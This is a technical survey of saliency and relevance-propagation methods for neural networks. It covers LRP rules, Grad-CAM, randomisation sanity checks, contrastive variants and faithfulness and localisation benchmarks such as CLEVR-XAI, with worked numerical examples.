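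AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) takes its rules for multiplication and softmax from deep Taylor decomposition. When two activations are multiplied, each gets half the relevance of the product. The softmax rule expands the function around the observed inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of these rules.

Neither rule uses a root in the original sense. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. At such a point, the slope with respect to the zero factor equals the other factor, and the slope with respect to that other factor is zero. An expansion there can give relevance only to the factor that was set to zero, so no root gives two equal shares. Equal division is a choice based on symmetry, though it may be sensible, since Shapley values with a reference of zero also split a product of two factors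 equally.

With three factors, the rule depends on the order of multiplication. You et al. give the example $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the factors get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, so the rule fails implementation invariance, as Grad-CAM does. Setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by 24, which suggests that all three should count equally. Shapley values would give 8 to each.

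You et al. then trained a small attention network without softmax on handwritten digits, and computed its matrix products in two orders with the same weights. Both versions computed the same function, but their AttnLRP heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.79. The heatmaps' correlations with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in the class score after removing one pixel or token, were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, gave identical heatmaps for both versions but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. So a method can give the same heatmap for equivalent versions of a network without agreeing with the effects of removal.

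The softmax rule has a different weakness. If two tokens each have a softmax input of 5, each gets a weight of 0.5, and the slope of a weight with respect to its own input is 0.25. Extending that slope as one input drops from 5 to 0 predicts that its weight falls by 1.25, which is impossible because the weight starts at 0.5. The actual fall is 0.49. You et al. suspected that such errors matter in practice, and compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older method that treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and on long film reviews (IMDB).

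| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

The removal test removes tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant, and measures the difference between the two effects on the output. A larger difference is better.

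On SST, leaving out the Taylor-derived rules more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. On IMDB, leaving them out made almost no difference. AttnLRP did better on the removal test on one dataset and CP-LRP on the other. Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for long texts, because if a review contains ten words of praise, removing one may change the score very little. On IMDB, the leave-one-out scores did much worse on the removal test than either form of LRP. The comparison doesn't establish which method is better, but the one with the Taylor derivation has no consistent advantage.

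Researchers still use AttnLRP, and some test it by its results. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) applies it to language models that also take images or sound, which sometimes describe things that aren't there. The paper's method, LIME, adjusts the keys and values as the model generates each token, so that more of the relevance falls on the image or sound. On yes-or-no questions about which objects a photograph contains, LIME raised the average accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.83% to 87.89%. This suggests that the relevances are useful for estimating how much the model relies on the image. However, the best competing method reached 87% without using relevance, so most of the improvement was possible without it.

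## Whether the heatmap depends on the class and on the trained weights

Two simple tests can expose a bad heatmap, which a method can produce even if it has a mathematical derivation. The class test compares the heatmaps for two different classes on the same photograph to see whether they differ. The weight test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, usually from the top layer down, and recomputes the heatmap for the same class. If the heatmap doesn't change when the weights do, it can't reflect what the network learned.

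The two tests detect different faults. A program that colours in a hand-drawn outline of whichever object is named passes the class test but fails the weight test, because it never uses the network. Passing both tests is still only weak evidence that a heatmap explains the score, since a program could seed a random number generator with the weights and the class name, and its maps would change with either one without explaining anything.

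### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran the weight test in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they reset the top layer's weights to random values, then those of the layer below it as well, and so on down to the bottom layer. In independent randomisation, they reset one layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else. They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they reset in 17 stages, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes.

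They compared the maps from before and after with four measures: rank correlation of the signed values, rank correlation of the absolute values, structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and is 1 for identical maps, and a comparison of edge directions. To check the measures, they also compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four scores were close to zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test, while the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM failed because its fine lines come from guided backpropagation. When Adebayo and colleagues tested a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture for the trained network as for one with entirely random weights.

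After several stages of randomisation, the gradient × input map still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background gets zero whatever the gradient is, so even a random gradient gives a map in the shape of the digit.

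Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images, getting over 95% of them right, but did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, and their Grad-CAM maps were more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than this summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so they can have similar local patterns even when they highlight different places.

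Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) report in *When Explanations Lie* that the code for guided backpropagation also had a bug. The bug kept the maps identical when the early layers changed, so the X-ray example may overstate the problem. Using a different implementation, they found that guided backpropagation still failed when they randomised the later layers.

### Why z+ maps hardly depend on the class

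Montavon and colleagues showed deep Taylor heatmaps for only one class per photograph. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, compared heatmaps for different classes on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used nearly the same settings, with the z-B rule at the pixels and the z+ rule in the layers above. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three most likely classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. In photographs of zebras and elephants, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals.

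Gu and colleagues prove that including the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion gives the same rules, because those terms are zero for a ReLU neuron. This rules out the explanation that the first-order expansion is too crude. They instead blame the pattern of active neurons and of inputs that max pooling selects, which is the same whichever class we explain. But gradient × input passes back through the same active neurons, and its maps do change with the class.

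Sixt and colleagues give a better explanation, which starts by writing the z+ rule as a matrix multiplication:

$$R^{(l)} = Z_l\, R^{(l+1)}, \qquad (Z_l)_{ik} = \frac{x_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'k}^+}$$

Here $R^{(l)}$ lists the relevances in layer $l$. The matrix $Z_l$ has no negative entries, and each of its columns adds up to 1 because the rule conserves relevance. Its entries depend on the image and the weights but not on the class. The class affects only the relevances at the top, which each layer's matrix then multiplies in turn.

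Suppose every layer has two neurons with equal activations, and each neuron gives a weight of 3 to one of its inputs and 2 to the other. The matrix for each layer is then

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let one class start with all its relevance on the first neuron and another class with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
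| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

Each layer mixes the two values and shrinks the gap between them by a factor of five. After three layers, the two classes have almost the same map. The product of the matrices approaches one in which every entry is 0.5. Such a matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single column $c$:

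$$C = c\,\gamma^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

The result is $c$ times a number, whatever relevances $v$ we start from. So the class can change only the map's strength and sign, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference in strength.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they are never both non-zero in the same row, which here means that two neurons pass relevance to entirely different inputs. When these conditions hold, each multiplication replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of the old ones, so the columns draw closer together.

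Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In a convolutional layer, distant neurons share no inputs, so the mixing is local at first and spreads as the filters of successive layers overlap.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so how fast the columns converge matters more than their limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated a chain of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each filter as if it covered a single cell. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical up to rounding error.

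Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

rotates every vector by the same angle. It turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) into (−0.8, 0.6), and the two stay at right angles however many layers follow. Not every matrix with negative entries does this, so whether a signed rule keeps the classes apart has to be measured.

### How similar the maps become in real networks

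Sixt and colleagues tested a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and a 50-layer ResNet on 200 images. In the class test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The methods fell into two groups, one with an SSIM very close to 1 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods split the same way in the weight test, where the first group's maps stayed similar even after some convolutional layers were given random weights. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the normalised z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were practically the same.

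They also measured the convergence directly. They replaced the relevances in a late layer with random numbers, passed these down, and repeated this with other random numbers. The cosine similarity of the results is 1 if they point in the same direction:

| Method | Did random starting relevances converge? |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition, alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, excitation backprop | Yes, fastest |
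| Alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Yes |
| Alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | Considerably on the ResNet, less on VGG-16 |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, more slowly |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Yes |
| LRP-0 (gradient × input) | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

For the methods that converged, the similarity reached at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999. Using a different rule at the pixels doesn't prevent this convergence, because the w² and z-B rules also produce non-negative matrices.

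DeepLIFT is the best evidence that negative values matter. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each affect the other at every linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. But the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 1$ shows that having some negative relevance isn't enough. A larger $\beta$ reduced the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier.

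The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals during the backward pass and so isn't a plain chain of matrices. Sixt and colleagues have measurements for PatternAttribution but no proof.

They suggest that few people noticed the problem because most ImageNet photographs show a single object, and because it's easy to blame a strange map on the network. They add that such maps may be good enough for some purposes, such as explaining brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where the whole brain is affected and there is little evidence for a competing class.

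### Why Grad-CAM maps don't converge

Grad-CAM uses the true gradient, including its negative values. In the toy network for cats and dogs, the channel weights are 0.75 and −0.25 for "cat" and −0.25 and 1 for "dog". The two sets of weights point in very different directions, and Grad-CAM multiplies them directly by the feature maps. Because it stops at the last convolutional layer, it doesn't pass the result through a dozen more layers that could mix the two classes.

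The weights of the lower layers still affect Grad-CAM's heatmap, because they determine the feature maps, but the heatmap is coarse because Grad-CAM stops at those maps. Methods that continue to the pixels with the true gradient, such as LRP-0, also give different heatmaps for different classes, but these are noisy in deep networks. The z+ rule gives cleaner heatmaps by ignoring negative contributions, but this also makes them hardly depend on the class.

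### Objections to the weight test

A map can stay the same because the test is too easy to fail. In a picture of a single digit, a trained network should use the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to the digit because there is nothing else in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both the images and what the network learns from them, so an unchanged map may reflect the choice of task. They propose averaging over several tasks that could have produced the image:

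$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

where $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network.

They then designed tasks in which the trained network should use only part of the image. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only one determined the label. An 18-layer ResNet learned this task with about 77% accuracy. In their example, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for one with random weights. The plain gradient gave the same result.

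This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the trained weights. But Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed in every layer, so the trained network's lower layers may have learned to suppress the baboon. They didn't randomise only the top layers, compare one network's heatmaps for two classes, or test the z+ rule, so their experiments don't refute the result from Sixt and colleagues.

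Binder and colleagues criticise top-down randomisation in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Resetting the top layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, because the forward pass computes those first. Neurons with large activations are therefore still likely to contribute strongly under random weights. If two neurons have activations of 10 and 0.1, and we draw their new weights from the same normal distribution, the first neuron makes the larger contribution in about 99.4% of draws. A faithful map of the randomised network should therefore still highlight much of what the first neuron responds to.

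Binder and colleagues also found that methods can rank differently in this test than in tests that cover up parts of the image. Their argument is a good reason not to automatically treat a high similarity score as a failure. It is a weaker reason to excuse similar heatmaps in the class test, where the network keeps its trained weights. If a photograph contains a zebra and an elephant, the evidence for the two classes should lie in different places.

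Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that people misread the maps from guided backpropagation and the z+ rule. In their view, these maps show which information from the input the network used, not how important each pixel is.

The argument begins with a layer of random weights. In a small example, the input is (1, 0) and two active neurons have weight vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the layers above send back 1 to the first neuron and −1 to the second, the gradient is the difference between the vectors, (0, 1.42), which is at right angles to the input. Guided backpropagation drops the −1, leaving (0.71, 0.71), which is 45 degrees from the input. With many neurons pointing in all directions, the remaining vectors average out to the direction of the input. The map of a random network therefore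 looks like the image, and randomising the upper layers changes it little.

On VGG-16, maps from random weights resembled the image more closely than maps from trained weights, which lost the background and kept the edges of the object. In another test, Zheng and colleagues removed most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, and the maps changed markedly. They take this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' theory, which they read as predicting no change. But the theorem excludes matrices with empty or non-overlapping columns, and removing so many weights may well produce such matrices.

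Binder and colleagues' explanation was tested by passing back only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, or only the smallest 10% of those above zero. From the upper layers, both gave the same map, which suggests that large activations aren't the main cause. Convergence to rank one also predicts this result, since the starting relevances wouldn't matter.

Unlike the rank-one theorem, the explanation by Zheng and colleagues covers guided backpropagation, but it doesn't make the maps any more specific to a class. At best, the maps show what information reached the upper layers. Explaining why the network classified an image as "zebra" requires knowing which part of that information contributed to the score for "zebra".

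Such maps may still have a use. Zheng and colleagues fed guided backpropagation maps back into an 18-layer ResNet as if they were images. The network made more mistakes on images when its response to the map differed strongly from its response to the image itself.

### Different rules for different layers

The most common remedy is to use a signed rule near the output, where the classes differ most, and a positive or nearly positive rule below, where signed rules give noisy maps. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended a combination of this kind as best practice in 2020. The published versions differ in detail:

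| Source | Near the output | Convolutional or middle layers | Near the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlbrenner and colleagues | LRP-0 | Alpha-beta | Alpha-beta |
| The same with a flat rule | LRP-0 | Alpha-beta | Equal division |
| *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* | Epsilon | Gamma | z-B |

The first two rows follow the description in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used its combination to look for networks that rely on misleading cues. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes the recommended combination as using LRP-0, epsilon and gamma for different types of layer, so a reader can't tell from the combination's name alone which rules produced a heatmap.

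Sixt and colleagues tested a combination of LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. When they randomised the weights of VGG-16, the maps changed mostly in how strong each region was, while the pattern inside each region stayed much the same.

The matrix from the earlier example shows why. Suppose LRP-0 gives the two neurons at one location relevances of 5 and 1 for one class, and 1 and −3 for another. After three more layers with the z+ rule, these become

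$$(5, 1) \to (3.016,\ 2.984), \qquad (1, -3) \to (-0.984,\ -1.016)$$

The location counts for the first class and against the second, so the upper layers have distinguished the classes. But for both classes, the split between the two neurons at that location is almost even, so it no longer shows which neuron mattered.

The upper layers therefore rescale a coarse grid, and the layers below add detail that hardly depends on the class. The combined rules can show that the zebra contributed to the "zebra" score and the elephant didn't, but the sharp stripes in the map aren't evidence that the stripes themselves contributed. Guided Grad-CAM has the same limitation.

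The remedy works less well for a ResNet, which has only one fully connected layer at the top. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 filters connect almost every cell with every other. Relevance then mixes across the whole image, and Sixt and colleagues found the combination didn't prevent this on the 50-layer ResNet. They didn't test the gamma rule, which probably converges too if $\gamma$ is large, since it is then close to the z+ rule.

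### Subtracting the competing classes

If two maps are nearly identical, subtracting one from the other leaves what differs between them. Gu and colleagues' contrastive LRP does this with a map for the class and a map for its opposite:

$$R^{\text{CLRP}} = \max\left(0,\ R - R^{\text{dual}}\right)$$

The opposite of "zebra" is a virtual class, "not zebra". One version of the method builds it by spreading the zebra score equally over all the other classes. Another reverses the signs of the weights that lead to the "zebra" neuron. The "zebra" and "not zebra" maps start from the same score and the rules conserve relevance, so the maps have equal totals and need no rescaling before the subtraction.

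In the matrix example, the maps after three layers are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). Their difference is (0.008, −0.008), and setting the negative value to zero and rescaling gives (1, 0), the first class's starting map. After ten layers, the difference would be only about 0.0000001, close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that networks usually use. Subtraction makes a small remaining difference visible, but it can't recover one that the lower layers have removed.

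On VGG-16, enough of the difference remained for the contrastive maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" to highlight the right animals, even where herds of both stood together. Gu and colleagues also applied both methods to eight neurons in the first fully connected layer, using a photograph of a toyshop. Ordinary LRP gave the same map for all eight, while the contrastive maps highlighted a toy lion for one, a gorilla for another and a monkey for a third. When the researchers covered the patch that a neuron's map ranked highest, that neuron's activation usually fell the most, so the differences between the maps reflected real differences between the neurons.

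For whole classes, they covered a patch of 9 × 9 pixels at the highest point of each map and measured the fall in the class neuron's activation:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, score spread over other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, weights reversed | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

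In this test, contrastive LRP improves on LRP, but guided backpropagation does best on VGG-16, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. The test hardly checks for class differences because most of the photographs show only one object, as in the ImageNet localisation tests. Gu and colleagues also note that their maps for similar classes still look alike. To represent "not zebra", contrastive LRP gives equal weight to all the other classes, so a close rival has no more influence than an unrelated class such as "teapot".

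*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives the strongest rivals more influence. Its method starts from the gradient of the softmax probability. To explain class $t$, the starting relevances are

$$R_t = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad R_k = -p_t\,p_k \quad \text{for every other class } k$$

With probabilities of 0.6 for "husky", 0.3 for "malamute" and 0.1 for "teapot", the map for "husky" starts from 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06 for the three classes. "Malamute" accounts for three quarters of what the method subtracts. Because the three values add up to zero, the map shows what favours "husky" over the other classes and no longer breaks down the husky score. The usual rules still apply below the top layer, and with the z+ rule they shrink the difference just as before.

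In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compared the classes' values at each pixel instead of subtracting them. A pixel with a positive value stays in the map only if no other class gives it a higher value, and a pixel with a negative value stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero. They applied this method to gradient × input and LRP.

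With random weights, each of $k$ classes is equally likely to win a pixel, so each pixel stays in a class's map with probability only $1/k$ and the map is almost blank. This is largely why the method passes the weight test. The method can also remove the pixel that decides which class wins. In the husky and malamute example, pixel $b$ contributes −2 to the husky's score and −4 to the malamute's. The husky wins only because of $b$, but −2 isn't the lowest value, so the husky's map shows zero there. Pixel $a$ stays in the map, although it adds 6 to both scores and so doesn't affect which class wins.

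For Grad-CAM, the subtraction is simpler, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. *Finer-CAM* (2025) explains the target class's score minus that of a similar class. If $\lambda$ sets the strength of the comparison, the channel weights become

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_k^c - \lambda\,\alpha_k^d$$

where $c$ is the target class and $d$ the similar one. Suppose two species of bird both have a weight of 3 for blue plumage, but only the target species has a weight for a wing pattern, which is 2. With $\lambda = 0$, the heatmap is the ordinary one and the plumage dominates. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 0 and 2, so only the wing remains. The method needs no photograph of the similar species, since its score for the original image is enough.

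According to *Finer-CAM*, class activation maps miss fine differences because they explain a single score, not because of how they compute the map. This fits Grad-CAM, whose channel weights still contain the difference between the two species. With the z+ rule, the computation is also a problem, and choosing a better target can't recover what the lower layers have mixed together.

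## How the methods score in tests of faithfulness and localisation

Even if a heatmap changes with the class and the trained weights, its highest values can fall on pixels that the network hardly used. To test faithfulness, researchers alter the highlighted pixels and measure how much the class probability changes. To test localisation, they compare the heatmap with an outline of the object. Grad-CAM scores better than the relevance methods on some of these tests and much worse on others, partly because different kinds of map do well on different tests.

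### Deletion and insertion

In the deletion test, or pixel flipping, researchers remove pixels in order of heatmap value, highest first. To remove a pixel, they replace it with a baseline such as black, grey or the same pixel from a blurred copy of the image. They run the network after each step and plot the class probability against the share of pixels removed. If the heatmap ranks the important pixels first, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small.

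Suppose an image has four regions. Removing them in the heatmap's order takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, where it stays, so the area under the probability curve is 0.25. Removing them in the opposite order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 after the four steps, and the area is 0.725.

The insertion test starts from the baseline image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good heatmap gives a large area. If both tests use the same baseline, restoring only the top region produces the same image as deleting the other three, so the insertion area equals the deletion area for the reversed ranking. Both areas are 0.725 in the example.

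In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the sufficiency of a set of image regions as the network's response when only those regions are visible, and its necessity as 1 minus the response when they are hidden. Insertion mostly tests sufficiency and deletion mostly tests necessity. If a network can recognise a cat from either ear, one ear is sufficient but not necessary, because hiding it alone leaves the probability unchanged. A heatmap that ranks that ear first would do well on insertion and start badly on deletion.

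Both tests depend on how the network responds to images unlike any in its training data. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, warn that this can make its predictions unreliable. Black squares may lower a photograph's class probability because the image looks damaged, whatever the squares cover. The baseline also matters, because replacing pixels with black can't remove a black cat.

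The area under a deletion or insertion curve means little without a baseline. Arras and colleagues recommend comparing it with a random order and with the best order found by brute-force search. A greedy search comes close to that best order. For an image divided into 64 regions, it repeatedly adds the region that raises the class probability most, which takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the network. Methods of this kind get the best insertion and deletion scores, but they optimise almost exactly what the test measures, including the network's responses to half-blank images.

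### Retraining after removal

Remove and retrain (ROAR) deals with unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. Researchers replace the most relevant pixels in every image with the average colour, train the new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. As a control, they do the same with randomly chosen pixels. The further accuracy falls below the control's, the better the heatmap's ranking.

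The weakness of this test is that the heatmap explains the original network, but the accuracy is that of a new network trained on pictures with the highlighted areas removed. Suppose the original network used only a cat's left ear, and the heatmap correctly highlighted it. When the left ear is removed from every picture, the new network can learn to use the right ear, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a heatmap covers exactly the animal, removing that area leaves a silhouette that the new network can learn to recognise.

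ROAR is therefore better at showing which pixels carry information missing from the rest of the image than at showing which pixels a given network used. It also requires a full training run for each method and each share of pixels removed.

### Overlap with an annotated object

Researchers usually measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU). They threshold the heatmap to get a region, then divide the area this region shares with the object by the total area the two cover. The pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues also used, uses only the heatmap's highest value.

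Localisation tests compare a heatmap with the whole object, even if the network used only part of it. Suppose a cat covers 100 cells of a picture, and the network recognises it by its head, which covers 20. A heatmap that marks exactly the head has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.2 with the cat. One that marks the whole cat scores a perfect 1, although the network didn't use four fifths of the marked area. Both maps pass the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest value falls on the object. A dot in the middle of the picture also passes if the cat is centred.

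A more basic problem, as with the brain tumour scans, is that the network may not have used the object. Arras and colleagues cite image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and that detect sheep in an empty, hilly landscape. High overlap is evidence of faithfulness only if we already know the network relied on the object, and with a photograph, that is usually what we want to find out.

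### CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues designed the CLEVR-XAI benchmark so that the relevant object is known in advance. It contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 geometric solids on a plain grey surface, and questions about them. Of these questions, 39,761 ask about a single object, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and another 100,000 involve counting, comparing or spatial relations. Because the background is the same in every scene, it carries no information. Different questions about the same scene concern different objects, so a method that outlines everything in the picture will do badly.

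Ten methods were tested on a relation network, which answers questions about images. Its four convolutional layers reduce the image to an 8 × 8 grid of cells. The network then combines every pair of cells with a numerical summary of the question, and its fully connected layers choose one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly.

Their main measure is mass accuracy, the share of the heatmap's total value that falls on the object. If the values on the object add up to 6 and those elsewhere add up to 2, mass accuracy is 0.75. Rank accuracy is the share of the N highest-ranked pixels that fall on the object, where N is the number of pixels in the object. Neither measure requires the heatmap to fill the object, so a map of only the cat's head could get a mass accuracy of 1.

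The table shows the average mass accuracy for correctly answered single-object questions:

| Method | All objects | Larger objects only |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with deep Taylor rules | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

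The best version of LRP used the usual deep Taylor rules, which are alpha-beta with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in the hidden layers and z-B at the pixels. Grad-CAM and deconvolution were by far the worst of the ten methods, and Grad-CAM did even worse than gradient × input.

Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's poor result to its averaging of the gradient. This network is hard for Grad-CAM because the question enters only after the last convolutional layer. The feature maps are therefore the same for every question, and only the gradient can indicate the right object. Averaging the gradient over each map discards much of that information.

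Averaging is probably only part of the cause. When the researchers counted any object in the scene as correct, LRP, excitation backprop and integrated gradients put over 90% of their total value on objects. No other method exceeded 73%, so at least 27% of Grad-CAM's value fell on the empty background. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would produce such an error. The input images are 128 × 128 pixels, so each grid cell covers 16 × 16. If an object fills a quarter of one cell, a map that evenly highlights only that cell has a mass accuracy of 0.25.

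The scoring also favoured the other methods slightly. Their heatmaps have three colour channels, which the researchers had to combine into one value per pixel. Squaring the values gave the best mass accuracy because it exaggerates peaks. With a value of 3 on the object and 1 elsewhere, mass accuracy is 0.75, and squaring both raises it to 0.9. Grad-CAM's map has one channel and needed no such step. But squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels, and Grad-CAM also did badly on rank accuracy, so its poor result doesn't depend on the squaring. The researchers also left out images for which Grad-CAM's map was zero everywhere, which probably raised its scores.

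All these scores are best cases, since Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark itself. Some methods score much lower with less favourable settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its reference image but only 0.27 with the black image its inventors had used. LRP with the epsilon rule in every layer also scored very poorly. Someone who needs an explanation for an ordinary photograph has no outlined object to tune on and could easily choose the worse setting.

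Restricting the test to larger objects reduces LRP's lead over the plain gradient from 0.36 to 0.09. More of any map falls on a large object by chance, and Arras and colleagues add that questions about large, visible objects are easier for the network. LRP's score also rose, from 0.85 to 0.90, on questions that the network answered with a probability above 0.99999. The benchmark scores therefore partly reflect the network and the question rather than the method.

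They also checked their assumption that the network looks at the object it is asked about. An object's colour is visible only on the object itself, so the network must look there to answer a question about colour without guessing. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02 on these questions, which suggests that the assumption was reasonable for the other questions too.

### The same heatmap for a different answer

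LRP's high score seems to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' finding that heatmaps from this alpha-beta rule hardly depend on a network's upper layers. Arras and colleagues suggested in the journal version that the problem may become serious only in very deep networks. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* tests this on the same task. Sixt and Landgraf trained their own relation network to 93.47% accuracy and made 1,000 comparisons between heatmaps from the alpha-beta rule.

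Each scene had three heatmaps: one for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and one for the correct answer with a different question. The first two looked the same. Changing the question moved the highlighted area to other objects, and about ten times as many pixels went from one end of the brightness scale to the other as when only the answer changed.

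Sixt and Landgraf attribute this difference to the network's design. The network combines its summary of the question with the image features right after the convolutional layers, and training adjusts both together, so cells that match the question produce larger activations in the layers that follow. Because the alpha-beta rule follows large activations, it can find the right object without using the layers that decide between "sphere" and "cube".

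The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the evidence for both answers lies in the same place, as it does for the husky and the malamute. Even a perfect method should highlight the same object for both. A better test would explain two answers whose evidence lies in different objects, which requires a question about more than one object.

But the re-run does show that a mass accuracy of 0.85 establishes little. The benchmark scores where the heatmap falls, and the question alone determines where it should fall, so a method could get a perfect score while ignoring the answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained only the last layers so that the network labelled spheres as cubes, the heatmap would not show the change.

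### Comparisons with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM and LRP, with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally located the disease best, but all seven methods did worse than a human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the human benchmark was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse map.

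In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps for 912 scans had an average IoU of 0.72 with the lesions radiologists had outlined, and their highest value fell on the lesion in 91% of cases. The few lesions the maps missed were mostly under 3 mm across or low in contrast. An IoU of 0.72 is high for Grad-CAM, but the study doesn't compare it with the result of a relevance method.

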